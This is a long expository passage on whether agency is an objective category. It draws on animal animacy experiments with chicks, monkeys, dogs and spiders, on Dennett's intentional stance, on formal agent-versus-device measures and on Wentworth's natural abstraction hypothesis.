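Chicks can walk soon after hatching, so researchers can hatch them in darkness and control everything they see. Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010), in *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks*, used imprinting, the process by which a young chick becomes attached to a conspicuous object, normally its mother. The figures below come from Mascalzoni's doctoral thesis, *Origins of Sensitivity to Physical Causality and Animacy*, which describes the experiments in more detail.

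On its first day, each chick spent about 90 minutes watching a repeated animation of a red oval and a purple one. In the basic version, one oval moved up to the other and stopped on contact, and the second immediately moved off. Adult humans see the first oval as moving by itself and the second as being pushed. The researchers then put the chick in a runway with one oval at each end and tracked its position for six minutes. A chick with no preference should have spent half of its choosing time near each oval.

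| Animation | Chicks | Time near the oval that had moved first |
|---|---|---|
| First oval hits the second, which moves off at once | 102 | 60.7% |
| Order of movements reversed, so the ovals never touch | 137 | 45.0% |
| Second oval moves off three seconds after contact | 123 | 51.0% |
| Screens hide how the first oval starts and the second stops | 75 | 45.8% |

Only the first result differed significantly from 50%. In the second and third animations, both ovals seemed to start by themselves, so the chicks had no reason to prefer either. In the last, the first oval still knocked the second away, but the chicks could not see whether the first had started by itself. These results suggest that the chicks preferred an object that moved by itself, and not just the one that moved first or hit the other.

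The preference was modest, and the researchers excluded 189 of the 626 chicks for never choosing an end of the runway. The preference also concerns only the source of movement. Mascalzoni notes that attributing intentional agency to an object also requires evidence of a goal.

Later work has mostly confirmed that chicks hatch with such preferences. Lemaire and Vallortigara (2022), in *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, report that chicks prefer objects that change speed to objects that move steadily, and that two further experiments replicated this. The preference may not last long, since it had disappeared after two days in research on three breeds described in Medical Xpress' *Natural preferences behind early social interactions in newborns are timed* (2019). Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023) found no preference for another proposed cue, in *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects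 with stable body orientation*.

Chicks also respond to the movement of jointed bodies. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) showed chicks points of light that moved like the joints of a walking hen. The chicks preferred these to other patterns of moving dots, but they were just as attracted to points that moved like a walking cat, a potential predator.

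### Mixed results from monkeys, apes and dogs

Claudia Uller showed infant chimpanzees an animation similar to the one in the barrier experiment. Torabian and Grossman describe her study and conclude that chimpanzees also expect goals and efficient movement. This evidence needs some caution because Uller had retracted an earlier paper she co-wrote about chimpanzees and goals.

The evidence from monkeys is weaker. In *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes*, Schafroth, Basile and colleagues (2021) showed six rhesus monkeys twelve short films modelled on Heider and Simmel's. In some films, one shape seemed to respond to another's thoughts, for instance by coaxing it out of hiding. In others, the shapes had simpler goals, such as chasing, and in the rest they moved at random. People's gaze rests longest on the first kind and shortest on the last. The monkeys' gaze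 did not follow this pattern, and the amount of motion in the films could explain the differences that did appear.

However, the monkeys watched the films only 30% of the time, compared with 60–80% for films of other monkeys, food or predators. If the films didn't interest them, their responses may not reveal much about what they could understand. The researchers also point out that some of the shapes acted out mockery and seduction, which are not part of a monkey's social life.

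Other monkeys have done a little better. Atsumi, Koda and Masataka (2017), in *Goal attribution to inanimate moving objects by Japanese macaques (Macaca fuscata)*, trained two macaques to tell a chase between two dots from other movements. The macaques could still do this when the dots were as far apart in the chase as in the other movements. But Schafroth and colleagues object that animals in such experiments may learn over thousands of trials which movements earn a reward, without seeing any goal.

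*Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) showed macaques a demonstrator who reached for one of two objects. They looked for 2.99 seconds on average when she reached for a new object and 2.79 seconds when she reached for her usual one. This small difference was statistically significant only after the researchers pooled two species and adjusted for which objects the animals liked looking at.

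Appearance seems to affect whether marmosets attribute goals to something. Schafroth and colleagues report that marmosets looked longer when another marmoset or a monkey-like robot acted against its apparent goal, but not when a black box did. If appearance does have this effect, a human infant could attribute goals to a box when a marmoset watching the same movements would not.

Dogs may treat a wider range of things as agents. In *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs*, Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026) had dogs watch either a person or an unfamiliar moving object go to the same one of two targets ten times, then swapped the targets' positions. Before the actor turned, dogs looked longer at the target it had been visiting, now in its new place, than at the other. They did so whether the actor was a person, an object that had interacted with someone,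 or an object that had visibly started to move and changed speed.

The dogs also did so with the control object, which had first appeared already moving at a constant speed. Gedai and colleagues suggest that this object came to look self-propelled during the ten visits, when the dogs saw it start from rest. This is plausible, but it means the experiment cannot show whether signs of life led the dogs to expect a goal. An earlier video experiment by other researchers did not find that dogs expected either a person or an object to keep pursuing the same goal.

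### Jumping spiders on a treadmill

Spiders are a better test of whether different lineages independently came to use the same cues, because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. De Agrò, Rößler and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of biological motion by jumping spiders*, tested 60 jumping spiders. They held each spider in place above a polystyrene ball floating on air, so the spider turned the ball whenever it tried to turn its body. Two displays then moved in from opposite sides of a screen.

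One display showed dots that followed the joints of a walking spider. As in the Mundurucu experiments, a scrambled version kept each dot's path but not the shape of the body. In a random version, the dots moved the same distances in arbitrary directions. The spiders distinguished both the walking and the scrambled dots from the random ones but showed no preference between the first two, much as chicks had shown none between hen and cat.

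The spiders turned towards the random dots, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that this happens because the spiders' eight eyes have different functions. Some side-facing eyes detect motion over a wide area, while the large front pair see detail in a narrow one. If the side eyes have already classified something as an animal, the spider may do better to point its front eyes at whatever remains unidentified. In *Eye-specific detection and a multi-eye integration model of biological motion perception* (2024), researchers covered some of the spiders' eyes. Spiders with only one particular pair of side eyes uncovered turned towards the walking dots, as this explanation predicts, while spiders with only another side pair uncovered had no preference.

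### Inheritance and a shared planet

Lemaire and Vallortigara think that humans and chicks probably inherited their preferences from common vertebrate ancestors. If so, agreement between humans, chicks and dogs shows that the preferences are old, but not that the three species developed them separately. The shared preferences could still be good guides to which things are alive, and their survival for so long suggests that they have been useful.

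The spiders may provide more independent evidence. De Agrò and colleagues think separate evolution is more likely than inheritance from a common ancestor, because sharp vision seems to have evolved separately in vertebrates and invertebrates, but they say the question remains open. They have tested only one species so far.

Even if spiders and vertebrates developed the ability separately, they did so on the same planet, surrounded by animals with similar bodies. Spiders and vertebrates both have stiff segments that meet at joints, which is why a person's wrist stays the same distance from the elbow when they walk. A detector for such segments would miss a jellyfish, which has none. Other cues depend on local physics. Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023), in *A spontaneous gravity prior*, found that chicks hatched in the dark prefer things that move upwards, which on land usually takes effort.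 In deep water, however, bubbles also move upwards. Parovel reports that fast objects moving at a constant speed look alive to people, perhaps because friction would slow an ordinary object down. In empty space there is no friction, so any undisturbed object keeps a constant speed.

An efficient path round an obstacle depends much less on these local facts, since a direct route usually saves time and energy in water and on land. But the evidence that observers expect efficient movement comes mainly from human infants and chimpanzees, two closely related species. The cue that spiders share with us is much more closely tied to the bodies of certain animals than efficient movement is.

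### Responding to a cue without a concept

An animal can benefit from detecting agents without knowing what an agent is. *Seeing life in the teeming world* (De Agrò, Galpayage Dona and Vallortigara, 2024) argues that detecting living things does not require understanding that they are alive. It describes jumping spiders that attacked a projected grey rectangle and nearly always struck the black spot at its leading end, as if it were a head. Toads will snap at a bar that moves horizontally, but not at one that moves vertically.

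These mistakes do not prove that the animals lack a concept of an agent, because people also see bullies and victims in triangles. People can later say that the triangles were only drawings, but these experiments do not test whether a spider could correct itself. A better sign of a concept is that an observer uses one cue to expect a quite different kind of property. Kominsky (2022), in *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, discusses such evidence, including a finding that infants look longer when a furry object that moved by itself turns out to be hollow. Gedai and colleagues cite research in which five-month-olds expected a self-propelled object to have goals. The dog experiment looked for a similar connection, but its control could not establish one.

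The animal evidence therefore supports independent discovery only in part. It weakens the premise that our paradigm cases are just things that some human group calls agents, since chicks prefer self-moving objects without having met a human group. It may also show that evolution produced a detector for moving animals more than once. But such a detector is not a criterion of agency, because it would miss an oak tree, a bacterium too small to see and a beetle playing dead. None of these experiments tested whether animals notice that a thing maintains itself.

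A stronger test would use octopuses, whose ancestors separated from ours about as long ago as spiders' did and whose arms have no fixed joints. Researchers could show them the ball and the barrier, then remove the barrier. If octopuses also paid more attention to the pointless jump, this would be evidence that a very different lineage had come to connect movement with goals as well as with legs.

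## Criteria based on prediction, and how far observers must agree

An octopus that expected the ball to go straight once the barrier was gone would be predicting the ball's path from the ball's goal, without knowing what made it move. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that to have beliefs and desires is just to behave in ways that can be successfully predicted like this.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* relies on the thing's material and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that it will work as its designer intended, as we do when we trust an alarm clock without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and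 what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

The intentional stance works well for people, most other mammals and chess computers. Dennett thinks it works a little even for clams, thermostats and apple trees. For example, he advises people in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. He finds no sharp line between thermostats and people, but he thinks the stance lets us predict far more about people.

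Anyone can try the stance on anything, so the criterion applies universally, but it may seem too easy to meet. Suppose we say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. We would predict that it stays put, and it does. Dennett rejects this case because we already knew that the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The reward of zero has the same fault, since it fits whatever a system does.

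### The Martians and the stockbroker

This answer depends on what the observer already knows. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could foresee everything that happens on Wall Street by calculating the movements of particles, without supposing that anybody wants anything. If an agent is something that an observer needs the intentional stance to predict, then people are agents to one another but not to the Martians, so observers applying the same criterion would reach different verdicts.

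Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker telephone an order for 500 shares in General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. If they don't see that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and that the market would have reacted in the same way, they have overlooked a pattern in the world.

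He also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. Both overhear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and ask her husband to pick up some wine, since he is bringing his boss to dinner. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and cannot understand how the human got the right answer from so little information.

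One can object that Dennett's reply assumes an observer with our interests. The Martians could find the stockbroker's pattern whenever they liked. They can calculate what would have happened if he had used a different finger, so they can list all the movements that would have had the same effect on the market. They can also list all those that would have left the dust on his telephone undisturbed. We notice only the first list because we care about share prices and not about dust.

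*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* accepts some of this. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensations, and a chemist is unlikely to find anything that all these episodes share but the animal's other behaviour lacks. The intentional explanation groups them together. But the paper's case for such explanations mentions whether the grouping "answers to our interests" as well as whether it allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible.

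Even so, once the Martians ask what makes the share price rise, they cannot choose which movements count as an order to buy. The two lists of movements also differ in how much else they help predict. If the broker's movements amount to an order, we can expect a commission, a record of the sale and perhaps an angry client. We can predict little from the fact that they did not disturb the dust. An observer who cared about none of these things could still discover that the list of orders is connected to far more than the other list.

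Dennett adds that the Martians must at least have the concept of an intentional system. They observe, theorise and make bets, so they have to treat themselves and one another as having beliefs and desires. This is a reason to expect observers, at least those who communicate, to discover the concept independently. It is a weaker reason to expect them to agree on what the concept applies to, because beings who apply it to one another may not apply it to clams or to us.

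### What makes a pattern real

Ten years later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defined a real pattern without mentioning anyone's interests. On his definition, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, a picture might have 900 dots in ten rows, each row made of ten black dots, ten white dots, ten black dots and so on. Giving the colour of every dot takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), but stating the rule takes far fewer.

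The pattern can survive a good deal of noise. If a quarter of the dots, chosen at random, have the wrong colour, the rule still helps, because each dot is three times as likely to have the expected colour as the other one. An efficient code then needs about this many bits per dot:

−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.81

This comes to about 730 bits for the whole picture, plus a few for the rule. If half the dots are wrong, the rule saves no bits and there is no pattern left.

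Creatures with other senses or interests may notice patterns that we miss, but Dennett says those patterns were there all along. His most persuasive case is the Game of Life, a grid on which each cell switches on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. Anyone who knows the rule can predict the grid perfectly, so everyone is in the Martians' position. But a large enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer that plays chess. To predict its next move from the rule, an observer would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognised the chess program could predict it by looking for a good move.

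But the same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict most of what she does, but they fail on different occasions. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones that she will not. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones may have done better on other predictions, and their records may be equally good in the long run. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact that determines which theory describes her real beliefs, in which case the choice is up to the observer. In 1981 he had accepted that different cultures might attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person, but insisted that how well each interpretation works is an objective matter.

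Brown and Jones agree that Ella is an agent, since both predict her behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Observers could therefore agree about which things are agents without ever agreeing about what those agents want.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. They call a description of a system a *device* if it says directly which output follows from which input, and an *agent* if it says what the system is trying to achieve. An observer considers many possible devices and many possible agents, works out how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and averages within each group. If she gives the two groups equal chances beforehand, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives:

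P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions, and D is the average under the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and what is directly in front of it. With four possible last moves and six things that might be in front, it needs a rule for 24 situations. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it, but sometimes makes mistakes. The scores below measure how improbable each kind of description makes the triangle's path, so lower scores are better:

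| Path | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The scores are natural logarithms, so the difference of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means the agent descriptions make the path about 940 times as probable (e^6.85). The clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and something without a goal would be unlikely to get there.

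For the random path, the formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. But the observer had only two options, and a description on which every move is equally likely would have scored better than both, at 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6. The 92% therefore means only that the device descriptions fit the path less badly than the other option did.

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device score was 64.5 and the score for agents that keep a single goal was 92.1, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.3 and the verdict reversed, although the triangle's behaviour was the same. The verdict also depends on which goals are listed. Someone could say that the triangle that turns at walls wants to avoid them, but only the balloons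 were on the list.

The method also counts some things that do no planning as agents. One of the networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Kenton and colleagues' causal test, by contrast, would generally not count a program as an agent once it had stopped learning. The thermostat is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues because "heat if the room is below the target" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple.

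They describe their definition as mostly non-anthropocentric, and nothing in the formula refers to humans. But it requires a system with clearly identified inputs and outputs, so an observer must choose part of her frame before she can apply the definition.

### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

Other researchers measure how much assuming a goal helps to predict a system's behaviour, without comparing that assumption to a mechanical description. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure based on the principle of maximum entropy, which Ziebart had used to infer rewards. An observer assumes that the system tends to favour options that serve a particular goal, and adjusts the strength of that tendency to fit the system's behaviour. The system's score is how much better she can then predict its behaviour than by assuming that it chooses at random.

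Consider the mouse that can go left or right, and suppose it goes towards the more likely location of the cheese in 95% of its trials. Its score for the goal of getting cheese is:

1 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.71 bits

A mouse that always went that way would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0. A system also scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect, because none of its options serves the goal better than another.

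If the observer does not know the goal, she can try several and keep the one with the highest score, but she still has to decide which ones to try. If she includes goals such as "play exactly these notes in this order", a music box gets the maximum score.

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, argues that whole scientific fields differ in this way. He regards a model of something as an agent as a form of compression, which researchers choose because it predicts what they want to predict. His main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist might describe it with one equation for each tube of the mould:

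dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the density of the mould in tube i, ρᵢ* is the density at which the tube tends to settle, and the sum covers the tubes connected to tube i. The constants α and β set how strongly the tube responds to its own target and to its neighbours. In this model, the mould has a minimal kind of agency, with no memory or plan. According to Hallgren, developmental biologists see clear goal-directed behaviour by cooperating regions of the cell. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that the mould is an agent because it represents nothing, and computer scientists would treat it as carrying out an optimisation procedure.

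Hallgren concludes that these fields are choosing useful models rather than discovering inherent properties, but he adds that the models make different predictions. The control theorist's model implies that the mould will not improve with practice, which a researcher could test by putting the mould through the same maze ten times. If the mould got faster, the model would be wrong on this point, whatever purpose its author had for it. The remaining disagreement, over whether something without memory should be called an agent, is partly about what the word "agent" means.

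### A goal on a grid

In this invented example, two observers could disagree without either making a mistake. A system moves on a 10 × 10 grid and always heads for one square, going sideways until it reaches that square's column and then up or down. The observers, Ada and Bo, have seen what it does from each of the other 99 squares, and each wants the shortest description that gives every step correctly.

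They could write a lookup table with one of four directions for each square. A direction takes 2 bits, so the table takes 99 × 2 = 198 bits. Or they could name the goal and add a planner, which is a general procedure for getting from any square to any other. Naming one of 100 squares takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The length of the planner depends on the language. It takes 60 bits in Ada's language, which has short expressions for directions and distances, and 300 bits in Bo's, which has none.

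| Grid | Lookup table | Ada's goal and planner | Bo's goal and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 198 bits | 67 bits | 307 bits |
| 13 × 13 | 336 bits | 67 bits | 307 bits |
| 30 × 30 | 1,798 bits | 70 bits | 310 bits |

On the smallest grid, Ada confidently calls the system an agent and Bo just as confidently calls it a device. If each extra bit in a description halves the prior probability an observer assigns to it, Ada's odds in favour of "agent" are about 2¹³¹ to 1, and Bo's in favour of "device" are about 2¹⁰⁹ to 1. On a 13 × 13 grid, Bo also calls the system an agent, and on a 30 × 30 grid, both find the agent description far shorter.

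Watching the system cross the small grid another thousand times would not settle the disagreement, because both descriptions already give every step correctly. A new situation can settle it. If the square that the system heads for has a lamp on it, an experimenter can move the lamp. If the system follows the lamp, Bo needs a second table to describe its behaviour, for a total of 396 bits. With his planner, which works for any square, he only has to add the lamp's new position, for a total of about 313 bits. The planner is now the shorter description, so he agrees with Ada. If the system ignores the lamp and heads for the old square, neither description has to change and the disagreement continues.

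### When a device can contain the planner

Bo's device description was a table, but a programmer would more likely store the number of the square and write a short program that compares columns, then rows. This program is Ada's planner with the goal stored inside it. It is also a device description, since it specifies which output follows from each input. If storing the goal inside the program takes an extra 10 bits, Ada's best device description on the 30 × 30 grid falls from 1,798 bits to 80. The agent description is then only 10 bits shorter, whatever the size of the grid.

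Orseau and colleagues recognise this problem. Suppose the devices include every possible program, and each program's initial probability halves with every extra bit of its length. Some of these programs contain an interpreter, which can run any agent description. The cost of describing an agent as a device is therefore never more than the cost of describing it as an agent plus the length of the interpreter. If that length is c bits, no behaviour, however long, can give a probability of agency above this limit:

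P(agent | behaviour) ≤ 1 / (1 + 2⁻ᶜ)

With c = 10 the limit is about 0.999, and with c = 1 it is about 0.67. The comparison also works in reverse if goals are unrestricted, because we can describe any device as an agent whose goal is to do what the device does, using only a few more bits.

This result is an application of the *invariance theorem*. For any two general-purpose programming languages, A and B, and any data x:

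K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program in language A that produces x, and c is the length of a program in A that interprets B. The constant c depends on the languages but not on the data. Bo can write an interpreter for Ada's language once and use her short descriptions from then on, so his disadvantage stops growing while the savings from a good description keep growing. The theorem explains why Ada and Bo agree on large grids, and why the difference between agents and devices becomes so small if devices can be any program.

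The theorem does not specify how large c is. An observer who needed 2,000 bits to describe the planner would still prefer the table on the 30 × 30 grid. For any finite amount of behaviour, someone could invent a language that reverses the verdict, much as speakers who grew up with "grue" would find "green" the more complicated word. Dennett's definition of a real pattern has the same difficulty, as does a later version that Manolo Martínez and a colleague based on program length.

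A language can make only a limited number of descriptions short. Dennett considers someone who names each picture of dots with a letter, so that "F" seems to describe 900 dots very briefly. But a system that can name every possible picture needs 2⁹⁰⁰ names, so almost all of them will be about as long as the pictures. A language can shorten its descriptions of a few behaviours only by lengthening its descriptions of others, and a creature whose language needed very long descriptions for planners would predict badly in surroundings full of animals looking for food. This is a reason to expect some agreement about which languages are sensible, though it doesn't settle whether all observers would converge on the same concepts, a question the researcher John Wentworth raises.

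Orseau and colleagues suggest another way of limiting devices, the *speed prior*, which makes a program less probable if it takes a long time to run. A device that contains a planner then becomes less probable the longer it spends planning. But their agent descriptions are not penalised for planning time, so now everything may look like an agent. They propose to compensate by doubling the penalty for complicated goals. This is a sensible correction, but the behaviour gives no reason to double the penalty rather than triple it.

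### Motives that observation cannot settle

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) found a related problem in working out what people want. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so that more data could not resolve any remaining disagreement.

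Many combinations of planner and reward fit the same behaviour, as the mice that wanted and avoided cheese did. Three very simple ones fit any behaviour at all:

- The person values nothing, and her planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action that she values most.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action that she values least.

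Anyone who has a complete description of the behaviour can construct all three bad accounts with a few more lines of code. A realistic account needs much more detail. For example, people will pay different amounts for the same thing after thinking about an irrelevant number, and a realistic account has to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the realistic account to be more complicated than the three bad ones, so that a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer. They prove that the bad accounts are close to the simplest possible in any reasonable language, but they argue only informally that the realistic account is more complicated, and they call this claim a conjecture. They also admit that "reasonable language" has no settled definition, and that the realistic account would be the shortest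 in some languages.

The combination in which the person values nothing is a device description, since the planner alone determines the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues exclude it by stipulating that agents usually take the best step towards their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call stipulations of this kind *normative assumptions*, because they define what counts as approximately rational behaviour and no observation can establish them. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

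Human observers may not fully agree on how to explain behaviour. In a 1984 study, the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann cite this study and conclude that an account of someone's motives contains information about the cultural background of whoever gives it. This supports the argument from human naming, but only for judgements about what an agent wants, because both groups were explaining the actions of people, whom they presumably considered agents.

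### Which disagreements more data would remove

Observers who differ as Ada and Bo do should come to agree if they keep seeing the system in new situations and allow the same kinds of description. Success in familiar situations is not enough. In the discussion of jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), a blog post about Dennett, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why something that has behaved like an agent so far should keep doing so in circumstances nobody has observed. jbkjr replied that one can require the intentional description to work in new circumstances too, but that expecting it to work there takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. For the system on the grid, a table of 99 squares gives no prediction for a hundred-and-first, whereas the goal and planner give one that could turn out to be wrong.

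Observers with enough data may even converge on a single model. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of Dennett's essay collection, cites a theorem that Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield published in 2001. They group together all past histories of a system that give the same probabilities for its future. Apart from cases with zero probability, only one smallest set of such groups predicts as well as possible. Two observers who record the same variables would therefore arrive at the same set, whatever language they started from. But the groups are not labelled as goals or beliefs, so the two observers could agree about everything the system will do while one called it an agent and the other a device. The review leaves open what the theorem means for Dennett.

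More data would not settle this last disagreement, because it depends on which descriptions each observer allows. Observers have to decide whether devices can contain planners, whether agents can change their goals, and whether to count the time a calculation takes. These decisions need not depend on culture. Nozick's Martians can calculate as much as they like, so they have no reason to prefer a quick description to a slow one, and for them the difference between an agent and a device might be a few bits. Any observer with limited time does have a reason to prefer quick descriptions, whether it is a stockbroker, a spider or an alien with a slower brain than ours, but such observers may disagree about how much weight to give speed.

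## Whether aliens would draw the same line

Nobody has met an alien, so arguments about what aliens would count as an agent have to start from something we already know. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, started with the limits on space, time and materials that every problem-solver faces. He thought an intelligent being needs a concept of things to manage space and materials, and a concept of goals to manage its time. He expected aliens to have both because the concepts are easy to evolve and seem to have no easily evolved alternatives, though he called his arguments "very weak".

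### Counting machines

Minsky's best evidence is about arithmetic. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he worked through the first few thousand of the simplest Turing machines, imaginary computers that each follow a short table of rules. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one symbol longer, again and again. Minsky regarded this as a form of counting, and concluded that any mind that searches through simple processes will find counting long before it finds an alternative.

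He also thought that nobody could change arithmetic slightly. Suppose someone leaves out the number 4 and says that 2 and 2 make 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once everything is consistent again, she has only renamed the ordinary numbers.

Minsky suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals are isolated in the same way, but his search found no machine with a goal. He accepted that his principle must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. Planning is much more complicated than counting, so there may be many other ways to do it. Minsky could not prove that every intelligence solves problems by replacing a hard goal with easier ones. He relied on the fact that no equally powerful alternative was known.

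An alien could also plan its own day without supposing that anything else has plans. Minsky suggested that minds look for something responsible for every change, and that this habit leads people to believe in a self. The habit does not explain where aliens would draw the line, because a mind that had it would find a doer behind the rain as readily as behind a footprint. English speakers seem to show the habit when they say that "it" will start to rain, but this is weak evidence about minds in general, since Spanish speakers say "llueve", with no subject.

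### Agreement about agents and the evolution of crabs

In *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* (2023), Wentworth compares people's agreement about what counts as an agent with the crab body, which several lineages evolved independently. Once a biologist learns that crabs did not all inherit their shape from one ancestor, their other differences are no longer puzzling, but she has to explain why they look alike. Similarly, if each observer decides what to treat as an agent, as Dennett's intentional stance seems to allow, disagreements are easy to explain, but the wide agreement that Wentworth sums up as "Humans yes, rocks no" is surprising. He says that even when people disagree about a case, they often agree about which way a piece of evidence points.

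Wentworth thinks the intentional stance is correct but incomplete without an explanation of why observers agree about what counts as an agent. However, his evidence is agreement among humans, who belong to one species and learn from one another how to use words such as "agent". He compares this agreement to the separate evolution of crab-like bodies in several lineages, but human judgements are less independent than those lineages. Even the crab lineages all began with crustaceans that already had ten legs and a hard shell, not with more distant animals such as fish.

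Spiders and chicks respond similarly to moving dots, which may be a little closer to what Wentworth needs. Agreement with aliens would be better still, because aliens would share no ancestors with us and nobody would have designed them to resemble us. Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober stress the second point when they compare aliens with robots.

A commenter on Wentworth's post replied that agency may be objective even though nobody has yet defined it well. People once argued about whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid, and they were arguing about something real. The commenter thinks agents are more like heat than like "hot", which depends on the body of whoever feels it. One regularity behind the word might be that agents take in order from their surroundings and use it to create the order they care about, as an animal does when it eats and repairs itself. The commenter also expects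 "agency" to turn out to be several concepts, which would explain why people disagree about borderline cases.

Wentworth agreed with the commenter that people converge because of a structure in the world, so they still disagree mainly about the word "subjective". But the proposed regularity also covers a candle flame, which takes in fuel and keeps its shape for hours. To exclude the flame, we would have to say that it does not care about its shape, and then we would need a test for caring.

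### What reaches a distant observer

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth proposes what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis to explain why observers converge. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of the details. Under the hypothesis, many different kinds of minds that developed under selection pressure would arrive at roughly the same abstractions, mostly the ones humans use. These abstractions would come mainly from the small amount of information about each part of the world that still matters far away.

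A bottle of water contains more than 10²⁵ molecules. Someone across the room can find out where it is and which way it is turned, which takes six numbers, but not what each molecule is doing. To see why most details get lost, imagine a line of people passing on a yes-or-no answer in whispers, each of whom has a 10% chance of mishearing it. The probability that the nth person hears the original answer is:

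P = (1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2

This is 90% for the first person, 55% for the tenth and barely above chance (50%) for the thirtieth.

Wentworth has proved a general version, the *telephone theorem*, for worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. Let X be the state of the bottle, and draw a series of boundaries around it, each enclosing the last. Anything that X does to the outside world has to pass through each boundary in turn. If I(X; Bₙ) is the amount of information about X at the nth boundary, then:

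I(X; B₁) ≥ I(X; B₂) ≥ I(X; B₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

The amount of information can never rise and cannot fall below zero, so the losses must eventually shrink towards zero. Any information that remains far away must therefore pass from one boundary to the next almost perfectly.

This is a good reason to expect distant observers to have similar information about bottles, whatever the observers are made of. It is less clear that they would group some of what they observe as agents. Wentworth describes an agent as an abstraction, and its boundary as the boundary of that abstraction, but the theorem doesn't distinguish an agent from a volcano, which also has effects that people can detect a long way off. He had recently begun to think of agents as things that optimise what happens far away, which might distinguish them from volcanoes. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked which kinds of minds would converge,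 Wentworth said that the mathematics did not yet cover this.

His other evidence also comes from humans. A baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, although there are a vast number of ways to sort pictures into apples and non-apples. Nine dots, each black or white, can form 2⁹ = 512 pictures, and there are 2⁵¹² ways to sort those pictures into two groups. Babies must therefore already favour some groupings over others. Natural abstractions would explain this, but so would an innate human sense of similarity, which Quine proposed.

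The hypothesis also allows the way things are grouped to depend on purpose. Wentworth told AXRP that it makes sense to group whales with fish when considering body shape, and with mammals for most of what biologists study. Aliens might know everything we do about whales and still class them as fish because they cared more about shape.

### Other senses and other needs

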